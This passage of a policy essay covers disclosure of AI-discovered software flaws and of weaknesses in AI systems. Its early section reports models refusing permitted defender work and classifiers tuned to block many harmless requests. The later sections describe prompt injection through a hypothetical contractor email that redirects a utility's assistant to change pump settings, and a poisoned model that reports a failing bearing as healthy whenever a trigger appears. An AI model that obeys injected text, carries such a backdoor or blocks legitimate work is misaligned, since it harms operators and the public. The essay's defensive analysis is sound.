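Each new partner is another place where an outsider could get in. Suppose each organisation has a 0.5% chance per month of losing a working login. With Glasswing's first 50 partners, the monthly chance that at least one loses a login is about 22%. With 200 partners, it is about 63%. The 0.5% is invented, but the risk would still rise as partners are added if the new ones are no more careful than the old ones.

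A stolen login does less lasting harm than stolen weights, because the developer can see what the thief asks and cancel the account. Anthropic also limits the harm by making access keys for Defense Access expire within seven days. That is still a long time compared with the 15 hours or so that GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed to break into the AISI's hardened test network, though it did so with its safeguards off.

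One reported case fits this pattern. A headline on the technology site VKTR says that an unauthorised group reportedly got access to "Anthropic's Most Dangerous AI" within days of its launch. The headline alone does not show how the group got in, what it did or whether anyone was harmed. A model this valuable is likely to attract such attempts.

Before the April launch, a separate leak revealed the model's existence. Human error and a badly configured publishing system made a draft announcement public, according to Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*. The draft included a warning about models that could outpace defenders. The leak gave attackers advance notice of the model but no access to it.

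### When the model refuses a defender

Closed models can also fail the defenders who are allowed to use them, because security work often looks like an attack. An engineer may need to run an exploit against a test machine to check that a patch works, and a classifier can't easily determine who owns the machine.

In an example published by OpenAI, a user asks for a working demonstration of an already published flaw in React, a widely used tool for building websites. The default GPT-5.5 either flags the chat as a possible security risk or declines to write the demonstration and instead offers a scanner for vulnerable versions and rules for finding attacks in logs. The same model writes the demonstration for a verified defender but won't run it against a live website. GPT-5.5-Cyber builds a tool for attacking a live site, though in the example it tries the tool only on a local test server.

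A hospital in the middle of an attack would probably find the log rules more useful than the exploit, so this refusal might do it little harm. It would be worse off if the model refused to explain the intruder's malware. Both companies list malware analysis among the tasks they allow for verified users, but Anthropic warns approved users that the model may still refuse some permitted work. Anthropic also says it set Fable 5's classifiers to block many probably harmless requests, because this wide margin makes the safeguards harder to trick.

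These examples show the kind of refusal an incident responder would meet, but not how long a refusal has delayed the response to a real attack. Ransomware can shut down a hospital overnight, so even if an application takes only two days, the hospital needs approval before an attack. In larger organisations, an administrator also has to turn on access.

### The dispute over open-weight models

Defenders who want to avoid refusals and sudden cut-offs can use an open-weight model. They can run it on their own machines with no internet connection, which suits a plant that keeps its control network isolated. The model will work the same way next year, and no government can switch it off. They can also give it sensitive logs without sending them to an outside company, whereas Anthropic normally requires verified users to let it retain their data.

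Anyone can inspect the weights, but this is a limited advantage because reading billions of numbers doesn't reliably show whether a model has a hidden weakness. Owners can, however, test the exact version they use as often as they like. Running a large model takes expensive servers and people to maintain them, so a small-town utility would probably need a supplier to do it.

Attackers get the same freedoms. They can train away the model's refusals and work where no developer can see them. The US government can withdraw a closed model in an evening, as it did in June, but nobody can withdraw a model that thousands of people have downloaded.

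How dangerous this is depends on how far open models trail closed ones. AISI's mid-2026 tests put the gap in hacking ability at four to seven months. Anthropic's comparison after the June controls suggests there may be no gap on easy tasks. In that comparison, Kimi K2.7 matched Fable 5 on the flaws in the Amazon report, and its developer publishes the weights of its Kimi models. The gap probably still matters on hard tasks. The attackers that Britain's NCSC saw using cheap open models in November were exploiting known weaknesses, which is weak evidence that they did not yet have anything like Mythos Preview.

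If open models stay four to seven months behind closed ones, limits on closed models can delay attackers by about that long. Banning American open-weight models would add little to that delay while Chinese ones remain available, and it would leave operators that must work offline with fewer suppliers. Chatham House's experts have argued more generally that tighter restrictions won't fully prevent valuable AI technology from spreading. The case for restricting open weights is stronger when a model is well ahead of every other open one, because releasing it would shorten the delay for everyone.

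### What a 30-day head start is worth

Under defender-first access, the people who fix software get a strong model before the public does. This was the purpose of Glasswing, and the executive order encourages it too. How much early access helps an operator depends on how soon the operator can install the fixes.

Suppose the makers of banking software and pump controllers get a new model 30 days before its public release. They find a serious flaw and have a tested patch ready on day 20. A bank takes five days to install it and is safe on day 25. A water plant can install it only at a planned shutdown, which comes every 182 days. If shutdowns are spread evenly over the year, only one plant in 18 will have a shutdown in the ten days between the patch and the model's public release.

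| Head start | Days left after the patch | Bank, five days to install | Water plants with a shutdown in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 10 | Safe | 5% |
| 90 days | 70 | Safe | 38% |
| 180 days | 160 | Safe | 88% |
| 202 days | 182 | Safe | 100% |

If the plant's engineers need another 30 days to test the patch, the first three figures fall to zero, 22% and 71%. The draft order's 90-day period would therefore have helped far more plants than a 30-day period, but only if makers and operators, rather than the government, had received that time.

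The head start can also last past release day. If the public version has safeguards that work, most attackers will have to wait for an equally capable open-weight model. With a lag of four to seven months, 55% to 100% of plants would have a shutdown in time, before allowing for the extra testing.

The table's figures are based on the assumption that attackers can't use the flaw until they have the strong model. That is optimistic, because weaker models can already turn some patches into exploits. If attackers can use the flaw as soon as the patch appears, on day 20, the bank is exposed for five days and the average plant for 91.

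Without early access, the makers would begin work on day 30 and release the patch on day 50. If attackers found the flaw on day 30, the bank would be exposed for 25 days and the average plant for 111. Early access shortens each exposure by 20 days, which is an 80% cut for the bank but only 18% for the plant.

The plant gains more if it also gets a way to block the attack without restarting anything. OpenAI describes how network companies can use filtering rules to blunt likely attacks before patches arrive, with its models helping to review the rules. If the pump controller's maker sent the plant a suitable firewall rule on day 20 and an engineer installed it the next day, the plant would be exposed for one day instead of 91, provided the attack had to pass through that firewall.

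## When should a vulnerability found by AI be made public?

A firewall rule that blocks an attack also shows anyone who reads it roughly where the flaw is. So whoever finds a flaw in a pump controller, with or without an AI model, has to decide whom to tell and when. The finder can publish everything immediately, tell only the maker and publish later, or never disclose the flaw.

If the finder publishes at once, the plants that own the affected controller bear most of the risk. Their engineers learn of the flaw on the same day as attackers and can disconnect it, but they have no patch. Under coordinated disclosure, the plants unknowingly bear the risk that someone else will find the flaw during the embargo. The finder and the maker judge that risk acceptable without giving the plants a say. If the finder never tells anyone, the risk continues indefinitely because the maker can't fix a flaw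 it hasn't heard of. This mainly benefits a finder who wants to use the flaw, such as an intelligence agency.

Coordinated disclosure usually comes with a deadline, because makers don't always act on reports. With a deadline, the maker knows in advance when the vulnerability will be made public and has a reason to fix it first. CISA's *Binding Operational Directive 20-01*, which required federal agencies to publish disclosure policies, explains that a person who reports a vulnerability and hears nothing back may assume no fix is coming and go public to force one.

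### What the theory predicts

The law professor Peter Swire argued in *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (2004) that disclosure improves security when it helps defenders more than attackers. Secrecy works well for a defence that attackers rarely meet and can't study, such as a hidden trap, but badly when they can try repeatedly, learn from each attempt and share what they learn. Ordinary software falls into the second group because an attacker can buy a copy and test it for months. AI models make that testing easier, so they weaken secrecy further. But defenders benefit from publication only if they can act on it, so it may do little for a plant that can't patch its controller.

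*Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008) presents a mathematical model in which a public body sets the embargo and the software maker then chooses when to release a patch. The maker pays the whole cost of hurrying but only part of its customers' losses, so it usually takes longer than would be best for everyone. A shorter embargo makes delay more expensive for the maker.

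Suppose a pump maker can fix a flaw in 90 days, or in 30 days for an extra $200,000. While the flaw is secret, the plants that use the pump lose an average of $5,000 a day to attackers who found it themselves, and the maker has to refund a fifth of that. Hurrying would prevent $300,000 of losses but save the maker only $60,000, so it takes the full 90 days. Now suppose the finder will publish on day 30, after which an unpatched flaw costs the plants $50,000 a day. The 60 extra days would then cost the maker $600,000 in refunds, so it pays the $200,000 and finishes by day 30. The plants' losses plus the maker's extra spending fall from $450,000 to $350,000.

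The deadline backfires if the maker can't patch any faster. A patch on day 90 would then leave the plants open to every attacker for 60 days, and the total would be $3.15 million. With these invented figures, the deadline does net harm if more than about one maker in 28 can't patch faster. If attackers get better at finding flaws themselves, the $5,000 rises towards $50,000 and a missed deadline adds less damage.

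Software makers seem to release patches faster once a flaw is public. Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010), in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, used records from CERT/CC, the disclosure team at Carnegie Mellon, and from the security website SecurityFocus. They found that disclosure made a maker nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. If a maker had a 1% chance of releasing its patch on any day, a rise to 2.5% would cut the median wait from 69 days to 27. Open-source projects were quicker than closed-source companies, and makers patched severe flaws more quickly. The data are about two decades old, and the makers in the study weren't receiving hundreds of AI-written reports. Disclosure also was not assigned at random, so part of the effect may come from which flaws were published.

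### How likely is someone else to find the same flaw?

An embargo protects nobody once an attacker has found the flaw, so its value depends on how often other people find the same flaw. Two studies from 2017 gave very different estimates.

RAND's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017) examined more than 200 zero-day exploits that a private group had collected between 2002 and 2016. The exploits lasted an average of 6.9 years before the public learned of the flaws they used. After a year, outsiders had found and disclosed about 6% of the flaws in a typical collection. *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) counted duplicate reports among more than 4,300 flaws in Chrome, Firefox, Android and the encryption library OpenSSL. Between 15% and 20% of these flaws had at least two independent finders within a year. For Android, the share reached 20% within 90 days.

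The two groups studied different flaws. RAND's came from people who wanted exploits that would last, and its method could detect a rediscovery only if it became public, so it missed rival spies who kept the same flaw secret. Herr and his colleagues studied flaws in popular products that many researchers were searching at once, often for rewards. In 2017, flaws in a pump controller were probably more like RAND's, because few people were looking for them.

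If the chance of rediscovery stays at *p* per year, the chance of rediscovery during an embargo of *d* days is 1 − (1 − *p*)^(*d*/365).

| Chance per year | 30-day embargo | 90-day embargo | 182-day embargo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 0.5% | 1.5% | 3% |
| 20% | 1.8% | 5% | 11% |
| 50% | 6% | 16% | 29% |
| 90% | 17% | 43% | 68% |

At RAND's rate of rediscovery, a 90-day embargo will probably hold. At 50% a year, someone else would find the vulnerability during about 16% of embargoes, although many of these second finders are researchers who will also tell the maker. If only one in ten is an attacker, the chance that an attacker finds it before the embargo ends is 1.7%.

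Nobody seems to have published a rediscovery rate for the period since models became good at finding vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) reports more rediscovery as models improve, but gives no number. A few cases are consistent with that. Patrick Garrity of the security firm VulnCheck went through Anthropic's public list of findings in June. His *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* notes several patches that appeared before Anthropic had reported the flaw, and an OpenSSL flaw that another firm, AISLE, had found and fixed well before Anthropic's report. Some of those early patches may just mean that the software's maker found its own bug.

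Anthropic's June test, in which weaker models found the same flaws as Fable 5, is less convincing evidence of rediscovery than it looks, because the testers gave those models the same tasks. An independent finder first has to choose where to look. The rediscovery rate of 50% a year is therefore a guess, though a reasonable one for popular open-source code. CISA may already have better numbers. According to its *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program*, the agency compares each new report with earlier ones to identify duplicates. If it published how often it finds duplicates and how far apart they arrive, people could use that data to choose an embargo length.

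### What a patch gives away

The maker's patch can also reveal the flaw. An obvious fix for the OpenBSD flaw, for example, would add the missing check on where the range starts. An attacker who compares the two versions can see the new check, work out what data it rejects, and send that data to machines that still run the old version. With closed-source software, the attacker has only machine code, but tools can match the functions in both versions and show which ones changed.

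Attackers were using patches this way long before AI. *Does Information Security Attack Frequency Increase with Vulnerability Disclosure?* (Arora, Nandkumar and Telang, 2006) found that attacks spiked when a maker patched a flaw the public hadn't known about. Mandiant's *How Low Can You Go?* (2024) reported that the average time to exploit a flaw fell from 63 days in 2018–2019 to five days in 2023. Defenders are much slower. According to figures quoted in Tenable's *CISA BOD 26-04* (2026), organisations fully fixed 26% of the flaws on CISA's list of known exploited vulnerabilities in 2025, down from 38% the year before, and the median time to fix one completely was 43 days.

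Some makers release "silent fixes", which repair flaws without mentioning them, in the hope that attackers won't notice. But an attacker can use an AI model to compare versions of every product and find the flaws, while a plant engineer who sees only "stability improvements" has no reason to ask for an early shutdown to install the update.

### Google and Anthropic shorten their deadlines

Project Zero, Google's team for finding zero-days, made the 90-day deadline famous by enforcing it. In January 2015 it published a Windows flaw two days before Microsoft was due to patch it. Microsoft complained that sticking to the deadline would hurt its customers, and Google soon added a grace period of up to 14 days.

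Project Zero has now dropped the grace period. From 2021 it had given makers 90 days to release a patch, plus 30 days for users to install it. Silvanovich (2026) announced in *Policy and Disclosure* on 13 November that the team will publish each flaw on a fixed day, whether or not it has been patched. One reason is that the team now finds several flaws a week in products where it used to find a few a year, so it can't negotiate over each one. Severity doesn't change the date, because it affects how much harm an attack would do but not how soon an attacker will find the flaw.

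Three days later, Anthropic announced a larger immediate cut. The table below combines the two announcements with Project Zero's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* and Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*.

| Finder and start date | Deadline | If the maker patches early | Deadline if attackers are using the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Zero, now | 90 days | Details still appear on day 90 | 7 days |
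| Project Zero, 2 February 2027 | 60 days | Details still appear on day 60 | 7 days |
| Project Zero, 3 January 2028 | 30 days | Details still appear on day 30 | 7 days |
| Anthropic, now | 90 days | Full details about 45 days after the patch | 7 days |
| Anthropic, 1 January 2027 | 30 days for high and critical severity, 45 for the rest | Full details about 30 days after the patch | 7 days |

Google asked makers for their views before deciding. The makers feared that a sudden cut in the time allowed for fixes would expose unfixed flaws to attackers, and that staff would rush to fix bugs reported by Google ahead of worse ones reported by others. They also warned that a maker with no hope of meeting a deadline might stop trying, which is how the deadline backfires in the pump maker example. Google responded by cutting the time in stages.

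The two policies differ on whether secrecy still protects users after a patch is released. Silvanovich calls the assumption that attackers will have an exploit immediately "a reasonable, though imperfect, model of attacker behavior" and thinks a waiting period gives users a false sense of safety. Anthropic wants to give users 30 days to install the fix before it publishes full details. Its experiments support both positions to some degree. Mythos Preview turned some of the Firefox patches into working exploits but failed on most, and a published explanation might have helped it succeed on those. Newer models presumably fail on fewer.

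### Thousands of reports and hundreds of fixes

Clubic reported in *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* that more than 100,000 new vulnerabilities had entered public records by mid-November 2026, over twice the total for 2025. VulnCheck attributes most of the rise to AI. The share that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%. At that rate, they would exploit about 1,400 of the year's flaws, a number defenders could manage if they knew which flaws those were.

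Anthropic's ledger gives the clearest view of software makers' backlog. A copy posted by Openwall (2026) shows that by 22 May Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws in open-source software and knew of patches for 97. By 2 November, Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 and counted 629 patches. The patched share doubled from 6% to 12%, but the number of reported flaws without a known patch tripled from about 1,500 to 4,458. Over those five months, Anthropic sent about 21 reports a day and makers finished about three patches a day. These figures may overstate the backlog, because 3,225 of the reports went out without outside review and may include false alarms. In May, Techzine reported that some maintainers, the people who look after open-source projects, had asked Anthropic to slow down.

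Many more findings haven't reached a maintainer. Anthropic's models had produced 37,966 candidates by November. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 94% as real, but only 1,862 of those reviewed had been sent to maintainers. At 21 a day, reporting the remaining candidates would take more than four years, though many would turn out to be false or duplicates. Disclosure deadlines don't cover this backlog, because they run from the day the maintainer receives the report. At a 50% yearly rate of rediscovery, a flaw that waits six months to be reported has a 29% chance of being found by someone else before its maintainer hears of it. For planned and completed reports, Anthropic publishes a hash, a short code computed from the details. The hash reveals nothing about the flaw, but anyone can use it later to check that Anthropic hasn't altered the record.

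Anthropic has also struggled to keep to its own deadlines. In June Garrity counted ten reported flaws that had passed 90 days without publication and 168 more that would pass that limit within a month. In November Anthropic acknowledged that some overdue high- and critical-severity flaws were still unpublished, and gave their maintainers another 30 days. Each delay is easy to defend, because publishing on time might have hurt a lot of people. But maintainers will hurry to meet a deadline only if they believe it will be enforced, and Anthropic will now have to enforce one of 30 days instead of 90.

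The new deadlines also exclude findings that no human has reviewed. *Anthropic Fast-Tracks AI Bug Reports to OSS Maintainers* (Kovacs, 2026) describes one source of these, OSS Scanner, a service that sends raw AI reports to projects that opt in. If the 3,225 direct reports count as unreviewed, nearly two-thirds of what Anthropic had reported by November would have had no deadline under the new rule. The exclusion spares volunteers from deadlines for bugs that may not exist, but real flaws in the unreviewed reports could stay unfixed and unpublished for a long time.

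### What changes when the flaw is in a water plant

Disclosure deadlines limit how long a software maker has to fix a flaw. For a web browser, the maker's work takes up most of the time needed to protect users, but a flaw in industrial software may require several organizations to act in turn. Anthropic's ledger includes a high-severity flaw in open62541, a free implementation of OPC UA, a standard that industrial machines use to exchange data. If a pump controller contains that library, the library's developers have to repair it, the controller's maker has to build and test new firmware, and the plant has to wait for a shutdown to install it. A 30-day deadline might run out before the controller's maker has heard about the flaw.

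Shorter deadlines therefore harm plants more than offices. In the earlier example of a patch that is ready on day 20, 38% of plants would have a shutdown in which to install it before Project Zero's current publication date, but only 5% would have one before the 30-day deadline planned for 2028. Keeping the details secret after the patch is released may also protect plants more than it protects browser users, because a maker may give its firmware only to customers.

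Under Anthropic's new policy, the company will agree a separate timetable with the makers of software that is hard to update, such as software used in critical infrastructure. Project Zero has no standing exception for such software. It can delay publication when disclosure would cause very widespread harm, but it has done so only five times in 12 years.

A longer embargo also keeps the plants from protecting themselves. Suppose 100 plants use a controller that none of them can patch for 182 days. If someone told them about a workaround, such as blocking one kind of network message, 85 of them would use it. The table shows how many plants, on average, would still be unprotected against an attacker who knew the flaw. The averages are based on the assumptions that anyone else who finds the flaw is an attacker and that each plant has a 0.5% chance of leaking a private warning.

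| What the maker does | Rediscovery at 6% a year | Rediscovery at 50% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Says nothing for 182 days | 3 plants | 29 plants |
| Warns the 100 plants privately | 6 plants | 9 plants |
| Publishes the workaround | 15 plants | 15 plants |

Silence is the safest choice at the old rate of rediscovery but the worst at the higher rate. The private warning does well at both rates, although with 100 recipients there is a 39% chance that it leaks. It depends on the maker knowing who owns its controllers, and a small utility that bought one second-hand from a local contractor may not be on anyone's list. It also depends on the plants acting on the warning. If only half of them used the workaround, the private warning would do no better than silence at the higher rate, and publication would leave 50 plants unprotected.

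Arora, Telang and Xu found a similar conflict in their model. If a workaround exists, the public body has a reason to shorten the embargo. But early publication can still raise the total cost, because it helps users who can apply the workaround and harms those who can't. The water plant in a town with one part-time engineer is likely to be among those harmed.

When no patch can be installed, then, the maker should warn known owners first and follow with a public notice if rediscovery or a leak looks likely. A useful notice would tell the plant:

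- which products and versions have the flaw;
- whether attackers are already using it, and what traces they leave;
- which connection to block or which function to turn off, and how that affects the process;
- when to expect a patch.

Plants don't need the faulty line of code or a working exploit, so the maker can hold those back until most plants have had a shutdown. The notice will still narrow an attacker's search somewhat. If attackers are already using the flaw, it is no longer much of a secret, and the notice should go out at once.

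### Deciding what to patch first

Plants and offices can't patch everything that others publish, so they need a way to rank it. On 10 June 2026 CISA issued Binding Operational Directive 26-04, which replaces its earlier patching rules for federal civilian agencies. CISA (2026) gave as one reason that AI may shorten the time between a patch and an attack. The directive ranks each flaw by four yes-or-no questions:

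1. Can someone outside the agency's network reach the machine?
2. Is the flaw on CISA's list of known exploited vulnerabilities?
3. Can an attacker automate every step of the attack?
4. Does the attack give total control of the machine, rather than partial control?

According to Tenable, agencies must fix an exploited flaw that gives total control within three days and check whether an intruder has already used it. Other combinations of answers allow three days (without that check), 14 days or 60 days. If all four answers are no, the agency can wait for the next major upgrade. In a trial at one large agency, only 1% of cases fell into the three-day group, and over 60% could wait for an upgrade. The old rule allowed two weeks for every newly recorded flaw on the exploited list. Agencies have until early December 2026 to meet the new deadlines in full.

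According to Inside Privacy, an agency can also extend its deadline by taking a system off the internet. That option suits a plant, which can often disconnect a controller months before it can patch it. But an exploited flaw that gives an attacker total control has a three-day deadline even on an isolated machine, and a plant with two shutdowns a year couldn't meet it without stopping the process.

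The directive doesn't bind water companies or hospitals, though CISA encourages them to follow it, and WaterISAC passed it on to utilities in *CISA Updates Vulnerability Prioritization Amid Accelerating Threat Landscape (BOD 26-04)*. A plant that adopts the four questions should add a fifth about what the machine does. Without it, a controller that sets the chlorine dose gets the same deadline as one that opens the car park gate if their four answers are the same.

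In a post on Luta Security's site, Katie Moussouris objects that at least two of the four criteria are subjective and differ between organisations. That seems overstated, since CISA publishes answers on the last three for every recorded flaw and leaves only the first to each agency. But CISA can do this only for flaws with a public record, so a plant can't rank a flaw that is still under embargo. That is a reason to publish at least the product's name and a workaround early.

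### The July guidance, and what Moussouris finds missing

Five weeks after the directive, CISA, the NSA and agencies from Japan, the Netherlands and Britain issued advice for companies that receive vulnerability reports. CISA's *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026) recommends that these companies publish a policy on how to report a flaw, promise not to sue researchers who act in good faith, and reply within a set time, such as two or three business days. It also advises them to avoid silent fixes and blanket non-disclosure agreements, to release workarounds by the promised date even outside their normal release schedule, and not to assume that customers have already secured their systems in other ways.

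The agencies leave makers and researchers to agree on the length of an embargo, but warn that a long one doesn't necessarily reduce risk, because attackers may find the flaw independently and each extra participant could leak it. That warning is a reason not to notify hundreds of plants privately, but the same document supports using a national response team as a go-between, and such a team could reach owners the maker doesn't know.

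Moussouris objects that the guidance leaves out the harder half of the job, which is investigating and fixing a flaw inside the company. She compares a disclosure programme without this internal handling to "an organism without a digestive system". The guidance cites one standard she co-wrote, ISO/IEC 29147, on receiving reports and publishing advisories, but not the other, ISO/IEC 30111, on internal handling.

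The omission is real, but the guidance does cover some of the same ground, advising makers to assess each report, put serious fixes ahead of new features, search for similar flaws elsewhere in the product and measure their own response times. It gives much less detail on how many people this work takes or who pays them, and the backlog suggests that most makers lack the staff or money to fix flaws quickly. By November maintainers had replied to 3,635 of Anthropic's reports and patched 629 of the flaws. A pump maker that follows the guidance but hires nobody to fix bugs will acknowledge each report within three days, then add it to the backlog.

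## How should vulnerabilities in AI systems themselves be disclosed?

Coordinated disclosure is a poor fit for some weaknesses in AI models, because the embargo normally lasts until there is a fix, and a developer may get a report of a weakness that nobody knows how to remove. By contrast, engineers can patch almost any conventional software bug, so a pump maker can clear its backlog by hiring enough of them.

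### Why a model is harder to patch than a program

The OpenBSD flaw came from one missing check. Once the maintainers add it, the attack no longer works on updated machines. An AI model has no equivalent line of code to correct. Its behaviour comes from billions of weights, and engineers usually can't tell which of them make it follow instructions in a malicious email. The developer can train the model to resist known attacks or put a filter in front of it, but these measures usually make attacks succeed less often rather than stop them completely.

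The same weakness may also exist in several companies' models, because they learn from similar text by similar methods. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) calls these universal flaws. One repair to a shared software library can fix a bug in many products, but each AI developer has to train its own model to resist a universal flaw.

A weakness fixed in an AI model can return when the developer retrains the model or a customer fine-tunes it, because the new weights may not keep the old resistance. A software patch, by contrast, stays in the source code and carries over to the next version. AI developers therefore have to save old attacks and try them again on each new model.

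In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in something the model reads for its user, such as an email or a web page. It resembles SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into a web form. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the data separately, so the database never runs data as a command. A language model has no such separation, because it only predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far. For this reason, the NCSC's David C thinks in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that there may never be a complete fix.

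An attacker can also poison a model's training data so that the model behaves normally until its input contains a trigger the attacker chose. A model that monitors pumps might learn to report a failing bearing as healthy whenever a certain code appears in the log. The developer can go back to a clean version if it has one and knows when the poisoning began.

In a safeguard bypass, or jailbreak, the attacker is a user who gets the model to do something its developer trained it to refuse. In a prompt injection, the user is usually the victim.

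### From a maintenance email to a pump

Suppose a water utility uses an AI assistant to read messages from its contractors. Someone sends what looks like a routine inspection report, but it contains text written to tell the assistant that a pump needs a different setting.

The damage depends on what the assistant can do. If it only writes summaries, an engineer may read a false one. If it also issues work orders, it may send a technician to close the wrong valve. If the utility has connected it to the control software, the message could change the pump's speed with no human involved. David C advises designers to assume that an attacker can do anything the assistant's tools allow, and to give a model reading an outsider's text no more power than the outsider has.

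The example is invented, but Google already offers rewards for reports of this kind of attack, including a hidden prompt that makes Google Home unlock a door, according to OODA Loop's *Google's AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K*.

If a researcher found the utility's problem before an attacker did, at least six parties would have a reason to hear about it:

| Who | What they can do | What they need to know |
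|---|---|---|
| The utility | Cut the assistant's access to the controls | That a message can hijack the assistant |
| The assistant's maker | Restrict its tools for every customer | A working example, and which tools it reaches |
| The model's developer | Train the model to resist the attack, or filter it | A working example and the exact version of the model |
| Other model developers | Test their own models | A working example |
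| Other utilities with the same assistant | Cut its access too | The product's name and the workaround |
| CISA or a national CSIRT | Warn owners the maker doesn't know about | The product's name and the workaround |

### How much to publish

The main argument for wide disclosure is that AI companies don't pass on the vulnerability reports they receive. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers publish them or share them with competitors, even when the competitors' models could have the same weakness. A researcher who tells only one company may therefore leave the others exposed. Operators also need the warning more than they would for an ordinary bug, because a plant that can't install a patch until its next shutdown can often disconnect an AI assistant the same day.

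The argument against publishing an example is that it may work for years. An attacker needs skill to turn a software patch into an exploit, but may be able to copy a hidden prompt into an email. Some utilities would miss the warning, and others might depend on the assistant too heavily to switch it off.

This argument is much stronger for withholding the working example than for withholding the warning. In the table, only the companies that build the models and the assistant need the example, while the utilities need to know which connection to cut. The finder could give those companies the example, with a deadline for testing their models and reducing the risk, and have the utilities warned immediately. A deadline is especially important here because an embargo that lasts until there is a complete fix may never end.

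A water plant cannot act on a warning about a jailbreak that gets a model to help design a weapon, so there is more reason to keep the details among developers and officials.

### What AI companies accept

Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined the disclosure policies of 264 companies that build AI products. They found that 36% had no public way to report a vulnerability, compared with only 8% of the companies that make the models. Only 18% of the 264 mentioned AI weaknesses in their policies. Ten policies accepted reports of prompt injection and four refused them, while three accepted reports of jailbreaks and eight refused them.

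The companies often exclude these weaknesses because of the same features that distinguish them from bugs. Meta excluded problems that researchers can't reproduce consistently, and OpenAI excluded some that it couldn't fix directly. Google explains in *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* that a jailbreak typically affects only the user's own session, which makes its impact hard to judge. That argument is reasonable if the model only says something rude, but it's less convincing if the user wants help attacking a power grid, because the attack would harm people outside the session.

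Policies have changed since that study. In March 2026, OpenAI (2026) began paying for prompt injections that hijack a user's AI agent, if the attack works at least half the time. This threshold excludes flukes, but also some attacks that would be useful to an attacker. If a prompt hidden in an email works only 10% of the time and an attacker sends the utility 20 such emails, there is an 88% chance that at least one succeeds. The programme still excludes jailbreaks, although OpenAI sometimes invites researchers to look for particular kinds in private.

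Anthropic pays mainly for jailbreaks that work across many questions about biological threats, and its *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* offers up to $35,000 for each. Participants sign a non-disclosure agreement and may not publish even a resolved jailbreak without the company's consent. Anthropic sets deadlines for most of the software flaws it reports to others, but sets none for itself in this programme. The danger of biological weapons justifies some of this secrecy, but it doesn't explain why a jailbreak that no longer works should stay secret indefinitely.

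### What public databases accept

Most companies track software flaws through the CVE Program, an international effort in which software makers and other approved organisations assign an ID to each publicly disclosed vulnerability. The program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), in force since 25 August, don't let these organisations refuse an ID merely because a product uses AI. Under the rules, they should also assign an ID even when no fix exists, as can happen with prompt injection.

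Another rule probably excludes many jailbreaks. A way around an "inherently imperfect" method of detecting or blocking attacks generally doesn't count as a vulnerability, and refusal training and classifiers are both inherently imperfect. It does count if the method is fundamentally ineffective or a particular version of it has its own flaw.

When one product inherits a weakness from another, whether it gets its own vulnerability ID depends on whether there was a safe way to use the other product. If an AI assistant's maker could have used the underlying model safely, for example by keeping it away from pump controls, the assistant gets its own ID. If no safe use exists, a single ID covers the shared weakness. Engineers could argue at length about which case applies to a model that can't separate instructions from data.

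NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues for the first view. NVIDIA, which makes AI chips and software, says that an ID should help users find and fix a specific problem, which an ID for a weakness shared by every model would not do. Its one possible exception is a deliberately poisoned model, because users can identify that set of weights and stop using it.

A flaw in GitLab, a platform for writing software, supports NVIDIA's view. Its record in CIRCL's *Common Weakness Enumeration* describes how an attacker could use prompt injection to read a private discussion, and lists the affected versions. Customers could check whether they had one of those versions and update it, although the underlying model was presumably as vulnerable to prompt injection as before.

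The approach works less well when the weakness is in a service. OpenAI (2025) generally doesn't assign CVE IDs to flaws on its own servers, and its policy excludes jailbreaks. Customers can't install a server patch, so the company has some reason to leave server flaws out. But if a flaw let outsiders hijack every assistant built on the service, utilities would have to decide whether to disconnect theirs. The CVE Program says a vulnerability should be published and get an ID if other parties need to act on it.

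Databases of AI vulnerabilities are still small. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) counts 40 vulnerabilities, all from 2022 and 2023, on the website of AVID, an open database of AI flaws. A plant engineer who relies on public databases of AI and ordinary software vulnerabilities would learn about a flaw in an AI assistant if its maker reported it, but probably not about a weakness in the underlying model.

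### One report for many companies

In 2025, Longpre and several of the same researchers called for standard reports on AI flaws, legal protection for the people who send them, and a way to pass each report to everyone affected. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) describes how a coordination centre could distribute the reports. Each report would carry tags, and organisations would subscribe to the tags relevant to them. Meta might subscribe to the tag for one of its models, and a government agency might subscribe to the tag for cybersecurity. A body that serves water utilities could follow reports on products its members use.

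FLARE-AI is an attempt to build some of this. Longpre and colleagues compared 12 existing reporting systems and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. The systems' forms had 7 to 53 fields. Most had a field for the model's name, but not for other details developers need, such as the model's version and whether the reporter used it through a website or another company's product.

Someone reporting a flaw through the FLARE-AI form first states whether it has already caused harm and whether someone could misuse it, then sees only the questions that apply. Six answers are required. The software produces a machine-readable report, and the reporter chooses which developers, databases and coordinators receive it. CERT/CC, MITRE and Hugging Face worked on the system, which has a public demo. The designers have not yet measured whether it increases reporting or speeds up fixes.

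FLARE-AI doesn't store reports centrally because collecting flaws in one place would create a target. But every recipient still has a copy. With ten recipients and a 2% yearly breach risk each, the chance that a report leaks while it is still useful to attackers is under 2% if a patch fixes the flaw after a month, but about 18% if a model weakness stays exploitable all year. So it makes sense to send the working example to very few recipients and a plain warning to the rest.

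### State AI laws and security researchers

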